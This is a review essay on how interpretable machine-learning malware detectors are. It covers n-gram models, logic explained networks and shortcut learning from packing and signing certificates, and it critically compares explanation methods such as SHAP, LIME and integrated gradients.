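In *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, Zak, Raff and Nicholas tested the idea more directly. They trained separate 6-gram models on the headers, imports, code and data of the company's files, then combined the four models' predictions.

| Bytes used | Accuracy, company files | AUC, company files | Accuracy, public files | AUC, public files |
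|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 87.7% | 0.956 | 76.4% | 0.982 |
| Imports | 88.7% | 0.940 | 83.8% | 0.929 |
| Code | 88.1% | 0.952 | 80.5% | 0.946 |
| Data | 84.4% | 0.929 | 69.6% | 0.949 |
| Whole file | 92.5% | 0.979 | 87.0% | 0.984 |
| Best combination of the four models | 89.8% | 0.904 | 83.6% | 0.816 |

The code model did about as well as the header and import models, so n-gram models can use code. But combining the models barely helped, which Zak and colleagues take as a sign that the code n-grams mostly repeat information in the headers and imports. For example, programs that import the same function may also share the code around calls to it. This is plausible, but the combined models had a lower AUC than any of their component models, so the problem may have been how they were combined.

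They also trained models on sequences of disassembled instructions. With instruction names alone, these models ranked the public files worse than chance. Separating different byte encodings of the same instruction raised the AUC by at least 25 points. The n-grams in the code section may therefore depend on encoding details that an analyst reading the disassembly would overlook.

*Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis* (Briguglio and Saad, 2020) compared ways of interpreting three kinds of 6-gram model: a logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network. The 10,896 files came from a Microsoft competition and belonged to nine malware families; none were benign. According to *Novel Feature Extraction, Selection and Fusion for Effective Malware Family Classification* (2015), Microsoft supplied these files without their PE headers. The study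 therefore can't show how much n-gram detectors rely on the header, or what separates malware from benign software.

The logistic regression was the easiest to interpret. In the part of the model that recognises the Kelihos_ver3 family, the strongest 6-gram had a weight of 4.39. Its presence multiplies the odds of that family by $e^{4.39}$, or about 81. For a file with none of the other chosen 6-grams, this raises the probability from 1.4% to 53%.

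A large weight did not make a feature necessary, however. Briguglio and Saad set the nine most heavily weighted 6-grams for this family to zero in every file. This caused only 24 more misclassifications, 17 of them among the family's 2,942 files. In the neural network, removing the four features with the highest relevance caused no new errors in the family. They interpret this as robustness to small changes in a file. It also means the list of top features leaves out most of the evidence the model could use. Similarly, Raff and colleagues had found that small changes in the training procedure could replace up to half of the chosen 6-grams without noticeably affecting accuracy.

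When decoded as text, eight of the random forest's top 15 features are fragments that fit the function names GetProcAddress and VirtualAlloc, such as "tProcA" and "irtual". Programs use GetProcAddress to look up other functions while running, and VirtualAlloc to reserve memory. Packed malware often needs both, but so does plenty of ordinary software. Another of the 15 is a standard sequence of instructions at the start of a function.

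Most code n-grams are harder to understand. Briguglio and Saad traced one six-byte n-gram back to a program, where it starts with the last byte of one instruction, includes two complete instructions and ends partway through a function call. They conclude that it is difficult to say what an n-gram represents without looking at a file that contains it.

Longer sequences are easier to recognise. *KiloGrams* (2019) describes 64-byte n-grams from EMBER's files that correspond to a piece of code, part of an icon and a Windows registry path that occurred in 10% of the malware. An analyst can look up what a program might do with that registry path. But a detector needs an exact match, so an attacker can remove the feature by changing one byte, and a longer sequence offers more bytes to choose from.

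### Models designed to be readable

Another approach is to train a model that produces its own explanations. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) does this with EMBER. A logic explained network is a neural network whose inputs are true-or-false statements, such as "the file has a signature". For each verdict, it selects the most relevant statements and joins them with "and" to form a rule. To describe the whole malware class, it joins many of these rules with "or".

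The full list of rules can be too long to read, so Anthony and colleagues keep only rules whose precision, the share of matching files that are malicious, is above a threshold. They raise and lower the threshold until accuracy stops improving. In their tests, the rules chosen this way were more accurate than those chosen by the standard method and matched the network's verdicts more closely. Keeping all the rules gave better predictions, but the full set was too complicated for a person to follow.

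They give four examples of rules for malware:

- The file has a high-entropy section, is not a DLL and has no debugging data.
- It has a section that is both writable and executable, and no debugging data.
- It has a high-entropy section and no signature.
- It has a high-entropy section and a section that is both writable and executable.

These rules are much clearer than a SHAP ranking because they show the direction of each feature's effect and how the features combine. A cybersecurity expert found all of them meaningful, but they mostly describe metadata and signs of packing rather than malicious behaviour. The writable and executable section comes closest to malicious behaviour because it lets a program change its own code while running, but legitimate packers use such sections too.

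The networks were somewhat less accurate than the best detectors that are not directly interpretable. Anthony and colleagues used 600,000 files for training and 200,000 for testing. They took the results for the last two models in the table from an earlier paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Benign files flagged as malware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic explained network, 10 features | 80.1% | 24.5% |
| Logic explained network, 50 features | 91.3% | 9.5% |
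| Logic explained network, 1,000 features | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| Logic explained network, all features | 87.0% | 11.8% |
| LightGBM | 93.6% | 6.1% |
| Deep neural network | 95.0% | 4.8% |

The loss of one to three percentage points in accuracy understates the increase in false alarms. The network with 1,000 features caught 91% of the malware but also flagged 6.5% of the benign files. Anderson and Roth's original trees caught slightly more malware and flagged less than 0.1% of benign files. Part of the gap may come from turning measurements into true-or-false statements, which discards how large a file is or how far its entropy exceeds the cut-off. Anthony and colleagues suspect that this conversion also explains the poor result with all the features, because it creates many extra columns and may add noise.

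The accuracies in the table are also for the networks, not the readable rules. Anthony and colleagues evaluated the rules in a separate experiment with 25,000 files and at most 30 features, so the most accurate network is not the model that gives the most readable explanation.

Concept learning, another readable approach, searches for logical descriptions that fit the malware. It reached 62–72% accuracy on 5,000 files, compared with 87% for a logic explained network. The best decision tree, which used 200 selected features, performed about as well as the network. The expert said concept learning produced more specific rules than the network, although from a small part of the dataset. The network's rules are so general that they cover many harmless programs. For example, the third rule completely matches a program that a small developer has compressed and released without paying for a signing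 certificate.

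## If one artefact is balanced out of the training data, what does the detector use instead?

Several of the readable rules that Anthony and colleagues extracted relied on signs of packing. If packing were equally common in malware and benign files, a detector would gain little from those signs. It might then learn to recognise malicious behaviour, or use another artefact, a trace of how files were built or collected that happens to separate the classes. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang tested this by raising the share of packed files in the benign class step by step and retraining the detector each time.

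### Six training mixes

The files come from a collection that Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) assembled for *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*. It contains 4,396 unpacked benign programs, 12,647 packed benign programs and 33,681 packed malicious ones. Each program has more than 56,000 features, including header fields, imports, readable strings, byte n-grams and short sequences of instructions.

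Each of the six mixes has 8,792 files, of which half are packed malware and half are benign. The share of benign files that are packed rises from 0% to 100%, by 20 percentage points from one mix to the next.

Mohammed and Zhang drew five samples for every mix and trained a TabNet on each. TabNet is a neural network for tables of measurements that selects a few features at each of several steps. Every network was at least 90% accurate. They then used TRUSTEE to fit a small decision tree to each network's verdicts. A feature's importance is its share of the tree's success in separating the two verdicts, so the importances in one tree add up to 1. They looked up the top features in the programs to see what the bytes were for. They repeated the experiment with XGBoost, a boosted tree ensemble.

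The table shows the leading feature in the five runs on each mix, with its importance in brackets where the paper lists it.

| Benign files packed | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the string QQSV in four runs, an instruction sequence in one (0.43–0.53) | identical to TabNet |
| 20% | certificate patterns | certificate patterns in two runs, QQSV in one, other text in two (0.48–0.52) |
| 40% | certificate patterns (0.46–0.56) | certificate patterns (0.50–0.59) |
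| 60% | certificate patterns | certificate patterns (0.50–0.55) |
| 80% | certificate patterns in four runs, part of a web address in one (0.56–0.62) | certificate patterns (0.49–0.57) |
| 100% | certificate patterns and other text | certificate patterns (0.47–0.64) |

### From a compiler trace to certificates

QQSV is program code that looks like text. The tool that extracts strings keeps any run of at least four printable characters, and four common instructions have the same byte values as the letters Q, Q, S and V. These instructions copy register contents to the stack, typically at the start of a function. Mohammed and Zhang found the sequence in the code sections of unpacked programs that also had a Rich header, so they interpret it as a trace of Microsoft's compiler.

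In the mix without packed benign files, QQSV occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs (69%) and in about 8% of the malware. Packing probably explains most of the gap, because the four bytes disappear from a packed file even if the malware was built with the same compiler. The detector had learned to treat visible compiled code as a sign of a benign file. In some runs, the top three features also included the highest section entropy and imports from the Visual Basic runtime, another trace of a build tool.

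Once a fifth of the benign files were packed, the detector relied mostly on byte patterns from signature certificates. One such pattern is part of the identifier that marks a certificate as valid for time-stamping. In the mix with 40% packed, it occurred in 67% of the packed benign files, 61% of the unpacked benign files and 4% of the malware. Another pattern, which ranked first in one XGBoost run on entirely packed files, comes from a certificate field that gives a country as "US". Packed files still contain these patterns because developers normally sign a program after packing it.

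At 20%, XGBoost had only partly switched from QQSV to other features. QQSV was still the top feature in one run. In two others, the top features were the fragments "oratio" and " Code ", which would fit "Corporation" and "Code Signing". Both phrases are common in certificates, so the model may have used the same evidence in a different form in these runs.

Instruction sequences also gained some importance. When 80% of benign files were packed, one of them was the second most important feature in all five TabNet runs, with an importance of 0.13–0.19. That was far below the leading feature, and Mohammed and Zhang call the contribution marginal.

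### A close runner-up

The counts may explain why the detector replaced QQSV so easily. On the first mix, a very crude detector that calls a file benign if it contains QQSV and malicious otherwise would be right 80% of the time. The same rule with the time-stamping pattern would be right about 79% of the time, if the pattern is as common in all the unpacked benign files as in those used for the 40% mix.

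The calculation can be extended to the other mixes by assuming that packed benign files contain QQSV as rarely as packed malware does:

| Benign files packed | Accuracy using QQSV alone | Accuracy using the time-stamping pattern alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 79% |
| 20% | 74% | 79% |
| 40% | 68% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 81% |

The certificate rule hardly changes, but the QQSV rule falls behind it once a fifth of the benign files are packed. The leading feature in the experiment changed at the same proportion.

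An attribution computed only on the first mix would not have shown this. QQSV had an importance of about 0.5 in most runs, and no certificate pattern reached the top three, although the two were almost equally informative on their own. A decision tree splits first on the slightly more informative feature, and the other is then assigned importance only for what it adds. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes cases in which neural networks also systematically relied on one of two equally predictive features.

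Changing the composition of the data therefore shows how the features the detector relies on vary with the dataset, which a single attribution can't show. QQSV was useful only while benign files were mostly unpacked, but certificates were useful throughout. A feature that ranks low in one dataset can rank first in another, even with the same model design.

Balancing removes only the correlation that somebody thought to balance. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes rebalancing in general as impractical for realistic problems with many spurious correlations. Mohammed and Zhang did not retrain with signatures equally common in both classes, so their results don't show what the detector would use in place of the certificates.

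### No malware with visible code

None of the six mixes contains unpacked malware, so they don't show how a detector would behave if some malware were unpacked. In the first mix, none of the benign files are packed, so packing matches the malicious label exactly. In the last, the benign files are all packed too, so packing can't separate the classes.

The omission also affects Mohammed and Zhang's main conclusion, that the detectors relied on artefacts instead of malicious behaviour. Every malicious program in the experiment was packed, which left a static detector little behaviour to learn from, so the choice of data partly determined the result. The conclusion may well hold for packed malware, but a detector trained on malware with readable code might use different evidence.

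The gap goes back to the source collection. Aghakhani and colleagues had 5,752 malicious files in which their tools found no packing. They inspected 20 of these by hand and found an unpacking routine in 18, so most of the "unpacked" labels were probably wrong, and they discarded all 5,752 files. Reliable examples of unpacked malware may be hard to find elsewhere too. *ViPER* (2026) labels 23.8% of its 100,000 malicious files as unpacked, but it uses a tool that looks for signatures of known packers and structural clues, so some of those files could be packed with custom packers.

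The mixes also differ in more than packing, because the packed benign programs that replace the unpacked ones are different software, not packed copies. If packed benign software includes more installers, for example, a new leading feature could reflect that difference rather than packing. This is less of a concern for the time-stamping pattern, which was about as common in both benign groups.

### How independent are the runs?

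Mohammed and Zhang tried to minimise the overlap between their five samples, but the first mix requires all 4,396 unpacked benign files in the collection. Its runs therefore all use the same benign files and differ only in their malware, which is why the count for QQSV is 3,018 in every run. (The paper's text gives at least 3,350, which conflicts with its table.) In the 40% mix, any two samples must share at least 878 unpacked benign files. Because of this overlap, agreement between runs is weaker evidence than agreement between five separate collections would be.

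For the first mix, XGBoost's five leading features and their importances match TabNet's to three decimal places, even in the run where an instruction sequence came first. Two such different models are unlikely to produce identical figures, so this seems likely to be a copying error, and I don't count these results as further evidence. For the other mixes, the XGBoost figures differ from TabNet's where both are listed, and they support the finding that a second kind of model also shifts to certificates.

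A feature called "similarity" was among the top three in three of the five TabNet runs on the first mix, with an importance of up to 0.20. It doesn't belong to any of the nine feature families that Aghakhani and colleagues describe, and Mohammed and Zhang don't explain what it measures. They removed two columns of VirusTotal results before training, so "similarity" could be a leftover column of the same kind. If so, the detector had information it would not get from a new file.

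### What the surrogate trees leave open

The importances describe TRUSTEE's trees, and the paper doesn't report how closely the trees matched the detectors. Each round of fitting used 10% of the files, or about 879. With 64 times as many features as sampled files, many different trees could fit about equally well. In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), TRUSTEE's developers, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, suggest starting with 30% of the data and 50 rounds of fitting, rather than the 20 used here. They warn that sampling too little data can produce trees that are too simple.

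Even a surrogate tree that matched all of a detector's verdicts wouldn't establish which features the detector needs. Jacobs and colleagues applied TRUSTEE to a network that distinguishes VPN traffic from other internet traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. The resulting tree reproduced every verdict in the test set using only three bytes. When the researchers changed those bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.955 because other bytes contained similar clues. It fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. By the same reasoning, a detector whose surrogate tree starts with QQSV might be little affected if QQSV disappeared from a file.

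Mohammed and Zhang did not remove QQSV or the certificates from any program and score it again. In the nearest test on this collection, Aghakhani and colleagues inserted strings and byte sequences typical of benign software into 2,494 malicious programs that their detector had caught. After an average of about 34 insertions per program, 2,483 of the programs evaded the detector. Such patterns can therefore change verdicts, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of certificates. On Android, *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) found that a new signing certificate alone let malware evade some antivirus engines.

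The estimate that 85–90% of the important features did not reflect malicious behaviour also needs care, because it fits the features' share of importance better than their number. Mohammed and Zhang don't publish a label for every feature, but they say they count instruction sequences as behaviour. Their tables for the first, third and fifth mixes list the top three features of each TabNet run, 45 in all. Instruction sequences make up 13 of these (29%) but only about 15% of the total importance.

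The distinction between behaviour and artefact is also inconsistent. QQSV, from the code section, and "jmp, mov, push, push" are both sequences of four instructions, but the first counts as a compiler artefact and the second as behaviour. Neither is malicious in itself, and compilers could produce both. A stricter definition of behaviour would raise the share of artefacts.

The EMBER test is the weakest part of the study. Mohammed and Zhang trained XGBoost on EMBER and applied TRUSTEE three times. In the first run, a single byte-entropy feature had an importance of 1.0. In the second, so did the import of GetDC, a function for drawing on the screen. In the third, the count of web addresses had an importance of 0.775 and one byte-histogram bin had the remaining 0.225.

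They conclude that the detector depends on a single feature at a time. But an importance of 1.0 means only that the tree used no other feature. A single dominant cue should have appeared in every run, unless training produced a very different detector each time. It is also hard to see how a tree that checks only for GetDC could imitate a detector with more than 95% accuracy. An unstable or badly fitting surrogate explains the results more easily. Reporting each tree's agreement with the detector would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

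### How many substitutes are there?

Other experiments support substitution without relying on a surrogate tree. Aghakhani and colleagues trained random forests on similar mixes from the same collection and counted the types of feature among the 50 most important. Byte n-grams made up 44 of the 50 when no benign files were packed, and 48 or 49 in the other mixes. When they trained a support vector machine, a model that looks for a boundary between the classes, strings made up 26 to 30 of the 50 and byte n-grams only 11 to 15. The most common type therefore depends on the model as well as the data, although the two models may have used some of the same evidence, because the same text can appear as a string and as several n-grams.

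To find out what useful information remains after packing, Aghakhani and colleagues also packed the programs with nine common packers. They trained a separate detector for each packer, so the detector could not use packing to tell malware from benign software. Using header fields alone, the detectors were over 90% accurate for every packer. For eight of the nine, the most important field was the size of the initialised data. Malware had larger values than benign software with five of these packers and smaller values with the other three.

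Detectors trained on eight packers and tested on the ninth used another substitute. Their most important features were byte n-grams from the headers of .CAB files, an archive format that installers often use. Packers usually encrypt an archive's contents but leave its header readable. In the original collection, 6,717 benign programs and 1,269 malicious ones had these n-grams, but a detector trained on that collection had not learned them because other features separated the classes better. When the held-out packer was kkrunchy, the detector relied instead on n-grams from the programs' version information. kkrunchy removes this information, and the detector flagged 83% of benign kkrunchy-packed files as malware.

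Deleting the leading features and retraining the detector is a direct way to look for substitutes. Jacobs and colleagues did this with a network attack detector that had an F1 score of 0.999. They deleted one group of features after another until only the options field of one packet header remained, and the retrained detector still scored 0.990.

Aghakhani and colleagues tried to remove all the useful evidence by writing a packer that encrypts the entire original program and stores it in the overlay. A detector trained on these files still reached 72.67% accuracy by using file size and file entropy, because benign programs in the collection tended to be larger. Its accuracy was 56.85% without those two features. It still had an advantage because the n-grams and strings had been selected from a collection with more malware than benign programs, which favoured patterns found in malware. When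 the researchers repeated the selection on a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy without the two features fell to 50%.

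## Do explanation methods agree with each other and with the detector?

Studies of Windows detectors usually apply one or two attribution methods, and few check whether the result reflects what the detector computes. Warnecke and colleagues set out a list of such checks, which later studies have mostly followed, and scored six explanation methods on four neural networks. None of the networks classifies Windows programs, so the scores apply to the detectors in earlier sections only by analogy.

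Two of the networks detect Android malware, one from features such as permissions and network addresses, and the other from an app's sequence of instructions. The third detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, and the fourth looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code. Three of the explanation methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP) use the network's internal weights. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only alter the input and record how the output changes.

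### How to score an explanation

The simplest check compares two lists of top features. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the $k$ features that two methods rank highest for the same file, their overlap is

$$\text{IS}(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

Two top-ten lists with three features in common have an overlap of 0.3. Warnecke and colleagues also used this formula to measure stability by running one method several times on the same file and comparing the lists.

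To test whether the highlighted features matter to the detector, they deleted them and scored the file again. They call the result descriptive accuracy:

$$\text{DA}_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the features the method ranks highest, and $c$ is the class the detector originally chose. If the detector relied on those features, its score for $c$ should fall quickly as $k$ grows. The area under this deletion curve is roughly the average score along it, so a smaller area is better.

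An analyst can read only a few features, so they also measured sparsity. They scaled each file's credits to lie between −1 and 1, made a normalised histogram $h$ of them, and calculated the share of features within a distance $r$ of zero:

$$\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(t)\,dt$$

If the area under this curve is close to 1, only a few features stand out. On one malicious app, LRP gave a scaled credit above 0.2 to 14 instructions, while LEMNA did so for 2,048.

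The last criterion considered here, completeness, requires a usable explanation for every possible input. The table shows the averages over the four networks for the other criteria, along with the time per file.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
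| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for someone who can't see inside the network. The results varied by network, however. On the source-code network, LIME did as well as integrated gradients in the deletion test (0.571 against 0.574). On the Android instruction network, only integrated gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal changed the score much. Their areas were about 0.50, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for the other four methods.

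### Different methods, different lists

On the source-code network, every method produced a different list of top ten features. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), working independently at the same time, found similar disagreement on Android. Their paper, *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, used LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that return rules, Anchor and LORE, to explain random forests trained on 295 features. The average overlap between methods was below 0.3 on every dataset.

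Some of the disagreement Fan and colleagues found comes from how they measured it. LORE's rules contained about three features on average in the detection task. When a rule of three features was compared with a list of twenty, their overlap formula could not give more than 0.26, even if all three features were on the list. But the overlap was also below 0.3 for lists of five, where the limit is much higher, so most of the disagreement is real. For one malicious app, LIME's and SHAP's top five features had only the permission to read text messages in common. LIME counted it as evidence of malware, while SHAP ranked it first and counted it as evidence against malware.

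A third comparison makes it possible to see which methods agree. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained a neural network on the 135 PDF features and published the top ten from each of eight methods. Two of the methods are new here. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's output with its output on a reference input, and occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records the change in score. Counting the features each list shares with that of integrated gradients gives:

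| Method | Features shared with integrated gradients' top ten |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 10 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 8 |
| SHAP | 6 |
| GradientSHAP | 3 |
| Plain gradients | 1 |
| LIME | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same ten features in the same order. This agreement is weak evidence that the features matter, because the two methods make closely related calculations and could share an error. Their list has only one feature in common with LIME's, but that doesn't show that either list is wrong. Methods can be correct and still rank features differently. For example, a plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while integrated gradients accounts for the whole difference from a baseline.

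Even the same method can give different results on similar detectors. Warnecke and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to a network with the 135 PDF features, and the two counts of JavaScript elements dominated the explanations of malicious files. Neither count is in the list that Bhusal and colleagues got from integrated gradients, which starts with the positions of images in the file. Warnecke and colleagues converted every feature to a yes-or-no value. If Bhusal and colleagues kept the original numbers, that difference alone could change which features lie far from the baseline.

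### What deletion can and can't establish

A deletion test at least measures the detector's own response, but the altered inputs may not resemble any real file, and the score may fall because the input is unusual.

Deleting features to test an explanation can produce inputs that don't correspond to any real program. The problem is mild for the Android features, because setting a permission to zero describes an app that doesn't request it, and such apps exist. But the network has two separate features for internet permission, and the test can delete one and keep the other. The problem would be worse with EMBER's features. A vector with a file size of zero and 300 imports describes an impossible program, and nothing in training determines how a detector should score it. For a raw-byte network, the obvious way to delete a byte is to replace it with the padding symbol, but in training that symbol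 appears only after the end of a file.

Deletion can also understate the importance of redundant features. If a detector treats either a certificate or a trace of Microsoft's compiler as enough evidence that a file is benign, deleting only the certificate from a file that has both leaves the score unchanged, even though the detector uses it. Briguglio and Saad's n-gram model behaved similarly when they removed its top features for one family.

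For this reason it helps to keep features as well as delete them. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, used three tests:

- Keep the highlighted features and randomise all the others. The verdict should stay the same.
- Copy the highlighted features into a file from another class. The verdict should change to the original file's class.
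- Randomise the highlighted features and keep the others. The verdict should change.

The first two tests check whether the features are sufficient for the verdict, and the last checks whether they are necessary. In the example with the certificate and the compiler trace, an explanation that lists only the certificate could pass the first two tests and fail the last. Randomised values cover a wider range than zeros, but they can still produce impossible combinations.

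Shreekumar and colleagues compared existing explanation methods with their own network, XSEC, on five tasks, one of which uses Windows programs. In that task, the detector sorts malware into families using 100 features from BODMAS, a public collection of Windows files. XSEC scores a file by its similarity to learned patterns and explains each verdict with the features those patterns use. It did better than LIME and SHAP across the tasks, but occlusion did best in the last test. This is unsurprising, since occlusion ranks features by how much the output changes when it replaces them, and the test measures nearly the same thing.

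The same overlap between method and test complicates one of Bhusal and colleagues' conclusions. They calculated how well the credit each method assigns to features correlates with the drop in the detector's output when those features change, averaged over their applications. Occlusion scored 0.676, close to DeepLIFT, while LIME scored 0.217 and SHAP 0.171. But occlusion's top ten features for the PDF detector are creation dates, page counts and similar details, which they regard as irrelevant to malware, so they conclude that numerical scores can be misleading.

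The explanation may be unfaithful to the detector, but an odd list of features isn't evidence of that. The detector might really use creation dates, in which case a faithful explanation should include them. An expert's opinion of the list can help assess whether the detector is any good, but not whether the explanation describes it accurately.

Fan and colleagues used another form of deletion. They flipped the values of the top features, removing permissions an app had requested and adding ones it had not, and checked whether the verdict changed. LIME did best, and with enough features flipped, nearly all the verdicts changed. SHAP came fourth of five for malware detection. This test has an obvious weakness as a measure of explanation quality, because adding a permission can change a verdict even if its absence had little to do with the original one. They had no independent record of the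 correct explanations for comparison, and they note that even experts can't reliably list everything a malicious app does.

### Do repeated runs give the same answer?

Gradient methods carry out a fixed calculation, so they return the same list every time. The versions of LIME, SHAP and LEMNA in these comparisons draw random samples. Shreekumar and colleagues ran each method with two random seeds and compared the top tens, which gives direct evidence for a model trained on Windows files:

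| Study and detector | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues, Android features | 0.480 | 0.257 | 1.0 |
| Warnecke and colleagues, Android instructions (top 50) | 0.040 | 0.007 | 1.0 |
| Warnecke and colleagues, PDF features | 0.446 | 0.411 | 1.0 |
| Warnecke and colleagues, source code | 0.446 | 0.440 | 1.0 |
| Shreekumar and colleagues, PDF features | 0.116 | 0.170 | 1.0 |
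| Shreekumar and colleagues, Windows malware families | 0.192 | 0.229 | 1.0 |

When SHAP was run twice on the same Windows file and detector, the two top-ten lists shared slightly more than two features on average. Two top-ten lists drawn at random from 100 features would share one on average, an overlap of 0.1.

These low figures depend partly on the experimental setup. Both studies used 135 PDF features, but LIME's overlap was 0.446 in one and 0.116 in the other. The studies used different networks, and the number of random samples probably matters too. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME 500 altered copies of each file, which is very few for an app with up to half a million instructions. More samples should make the lists more repeatable but take longer. In the Windows experiment, SHAP already took 1,872 seconds to explain the test set, compared with 21 for integrated gradients.

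The results also don't apply to most of the SHAP charts published for EMBER detectors. Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP, which samples at random, whereas the usual choice for tree ensembles is TreeSHAP, which doesn't. KernelSHAP's poor deletion score of 0.823 may mostly reflect sampling error, so it doesn't show that exact Shapley values would do as badly.

Fan and colleagues defined stability differently, as the similarity between explanations of the same app from detectors that perform almost identically. They trained random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared the explanations across the forests. The overlap was about 0.85 for LIME and SHAP and below 0.4 for LEMNA. The results were similar when the forests had 100 trees each and differed only in their random seed.

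SHAP seems more consistent across several detectors in Fan and colleagues' experiment than it does on a single detector in the table. The figures aren't comparable, because the two sets of experiments used different types of detector and different software settings. Random sampling must have caused much less variation in Fan and colleagues' experiment, or the lists could not have matched so well. Feature count can't be the main reason, since their detectors had more features (295) than either PDF network (135).

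Explanations can vary between detectors because the detectors themselves work differently. Coull and Gardner's networks used the checksum differently after training with dropout, and an accurate method should show this. Warnecke and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained new networks to imitate the Android-feature and PDF networks. LRP's ten highest-ranked features for the imitations had overlaps of about 0.7 and 0.55, respectively, with those for the originals. They suggest explaining an imitation when the original's weights are secret, but by their figures, three to five of the ten features would typically differ from those for the original.

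A method can be repeatable without explaining the detector's decisions correctly. A program that always listed a file's features in alphabetical order would be perfectly repeatable. Integrated gradients with a badly chosen baseline would give the same misleading explanation every time. Plain gradients had perfect stability in the comparison of six methods, but did slightly worse than LIME in the deletion test.

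### Explanations with nothing in them

LIME and similar methods gave no usable explanation for many benign files. These methods learn from altered copies of a file that the detector scores differently. Warnecke and colleagues found that, at least in some cases, about 5% of the copies must change class for a usable result. In the Android-feature experiment, 97% of the malicious apps met that threshold. The paper gives three different figures for benign apps, between 24% and 33%, so at least two-thirds fell short.

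They explain this by an imbalance in the features. A few features make an app look malicious, so deleting those at random often changes the verdict to benign. Deleting features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. In one case, plain gradients attributed a benign verdict to the app's touchscreen support, launcher entry and internet permission, while SHAP gave every feature zero credit.

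SHAP's result may be less of a failure than it looks. Its credits must add up to the difference between the app's score and the score of the reference, which here is an app with no features. If the detector already classifies that empty app as benign with near certainty, there is almost nothing to divide among the features. The accurate explanation would then be that the detector classifies apps as benign by default and nothing in this app changed that. A gradient method still produces a ranking here because it can sort even very small numbers. This makes it complete by Warnecke and colleagues' definition, but the top feature may have had almost no influence.

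TreeSHAP can also return empty explanations. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports all-zero credits on some overfitted models, although not in malware detection. The framework measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a tiny constant to every credit before comparing explanations. Two empty explanations then count as identical, so a method that explained nothing would get a perfect robustness score.

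### Retraining without the highlighted features

One way to avoid impossible inputs is to delete the highlighted features from every file, train a new detector on what remains, and measure its accuracy. The new detector is trained without the deleted features, so their absence can't distort its predictions. If accuracy falls much further than after deleting the same number of random features, the highlighted ones held information that the remaining features don't provide.

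If accuracy holds up, the result is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have been wrong or the new detector may have found a substitute, as Jacobs and colleagues' attack detector did. Retraining therefore tests what information the data contain and gives only indirect evidence of how the original detector used it. Warnecke, Fan, Bhusal, Shreekumar and their respective colleagues all left the detector unchanged when they deleted or altered features, so none of their rankings of methods is based on retraining.

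*MOLOT System Card* (2026) describes a model that looks for malicious software packages using summaries of what they do. The model classified one malicious package as benign with a confidence of 0.9995. According to SHAP, the largest contributor to this result was "session", a fragment of a file name. To fix this, the developers removed file and function names from the summaries and retrained the model. In the new version, network access and the presence of a web address pushed the package's score towards malicious.

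This is reasonable evidence that SHAP had identified a real weakness, since the model could no longer use the name and the explanation changed as expected. But the evidence comes from a single package, and retraining can change individual verdicts for unrelated reasons. Renaming the file and scoring the package with the old model would have been an easier and more direct check.

Another approach is to keep the detector and improve the deletion test. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a test designed to cope with the unfamiliar inputs that deletion creates. The way it checks this test may be its most useful idea for malware research. The researchers degraded one explanation method's output by increasing amounts, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. Their test reproduced that ranking more accurately than existing tests did. None of the malware comparisons checked its scores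 this way, so it isn't clear how large a difference in deletion area is meaningful.

### Randomising the detector

An explanation should change if the detector does. A simple way to test this is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and explain the same file again. If the attributions look much the same, they can't have depended on what the network had learned.

Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph. Its output is perfectly stable and can look like a convincing explanation of an image classifier's decision, but it does not depend on the classifier. They cite Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some widely used explanation methods for images are similarly independent of the model.

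An attribution method may highlight the header of an executable for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Bytes at the start of a file differ from padding or compressed data, and MalConv's fixed windows treat the start of a file differently from the rest. If a MalConv with random weights also gave the header a large share of the attribution, part of the header's apparent importance would come from MalConv's design and the attribution method. The studies of MalConv's use of the header don't report this comparison.

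Bhusal and colleagues randomised weights and published a score for each method, averaged over their applications. Integrated gradients scored 0.994 and LIME 0.134. They define the score as the correlation between the attributions before and after randomisation, which would mean that integrated gradients' attributions hardly changed. But they also mark higher values as better, which makes sense only if the score measures how much the attributions changed. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions, so we can't tell from these figures whether any of the methods passed.

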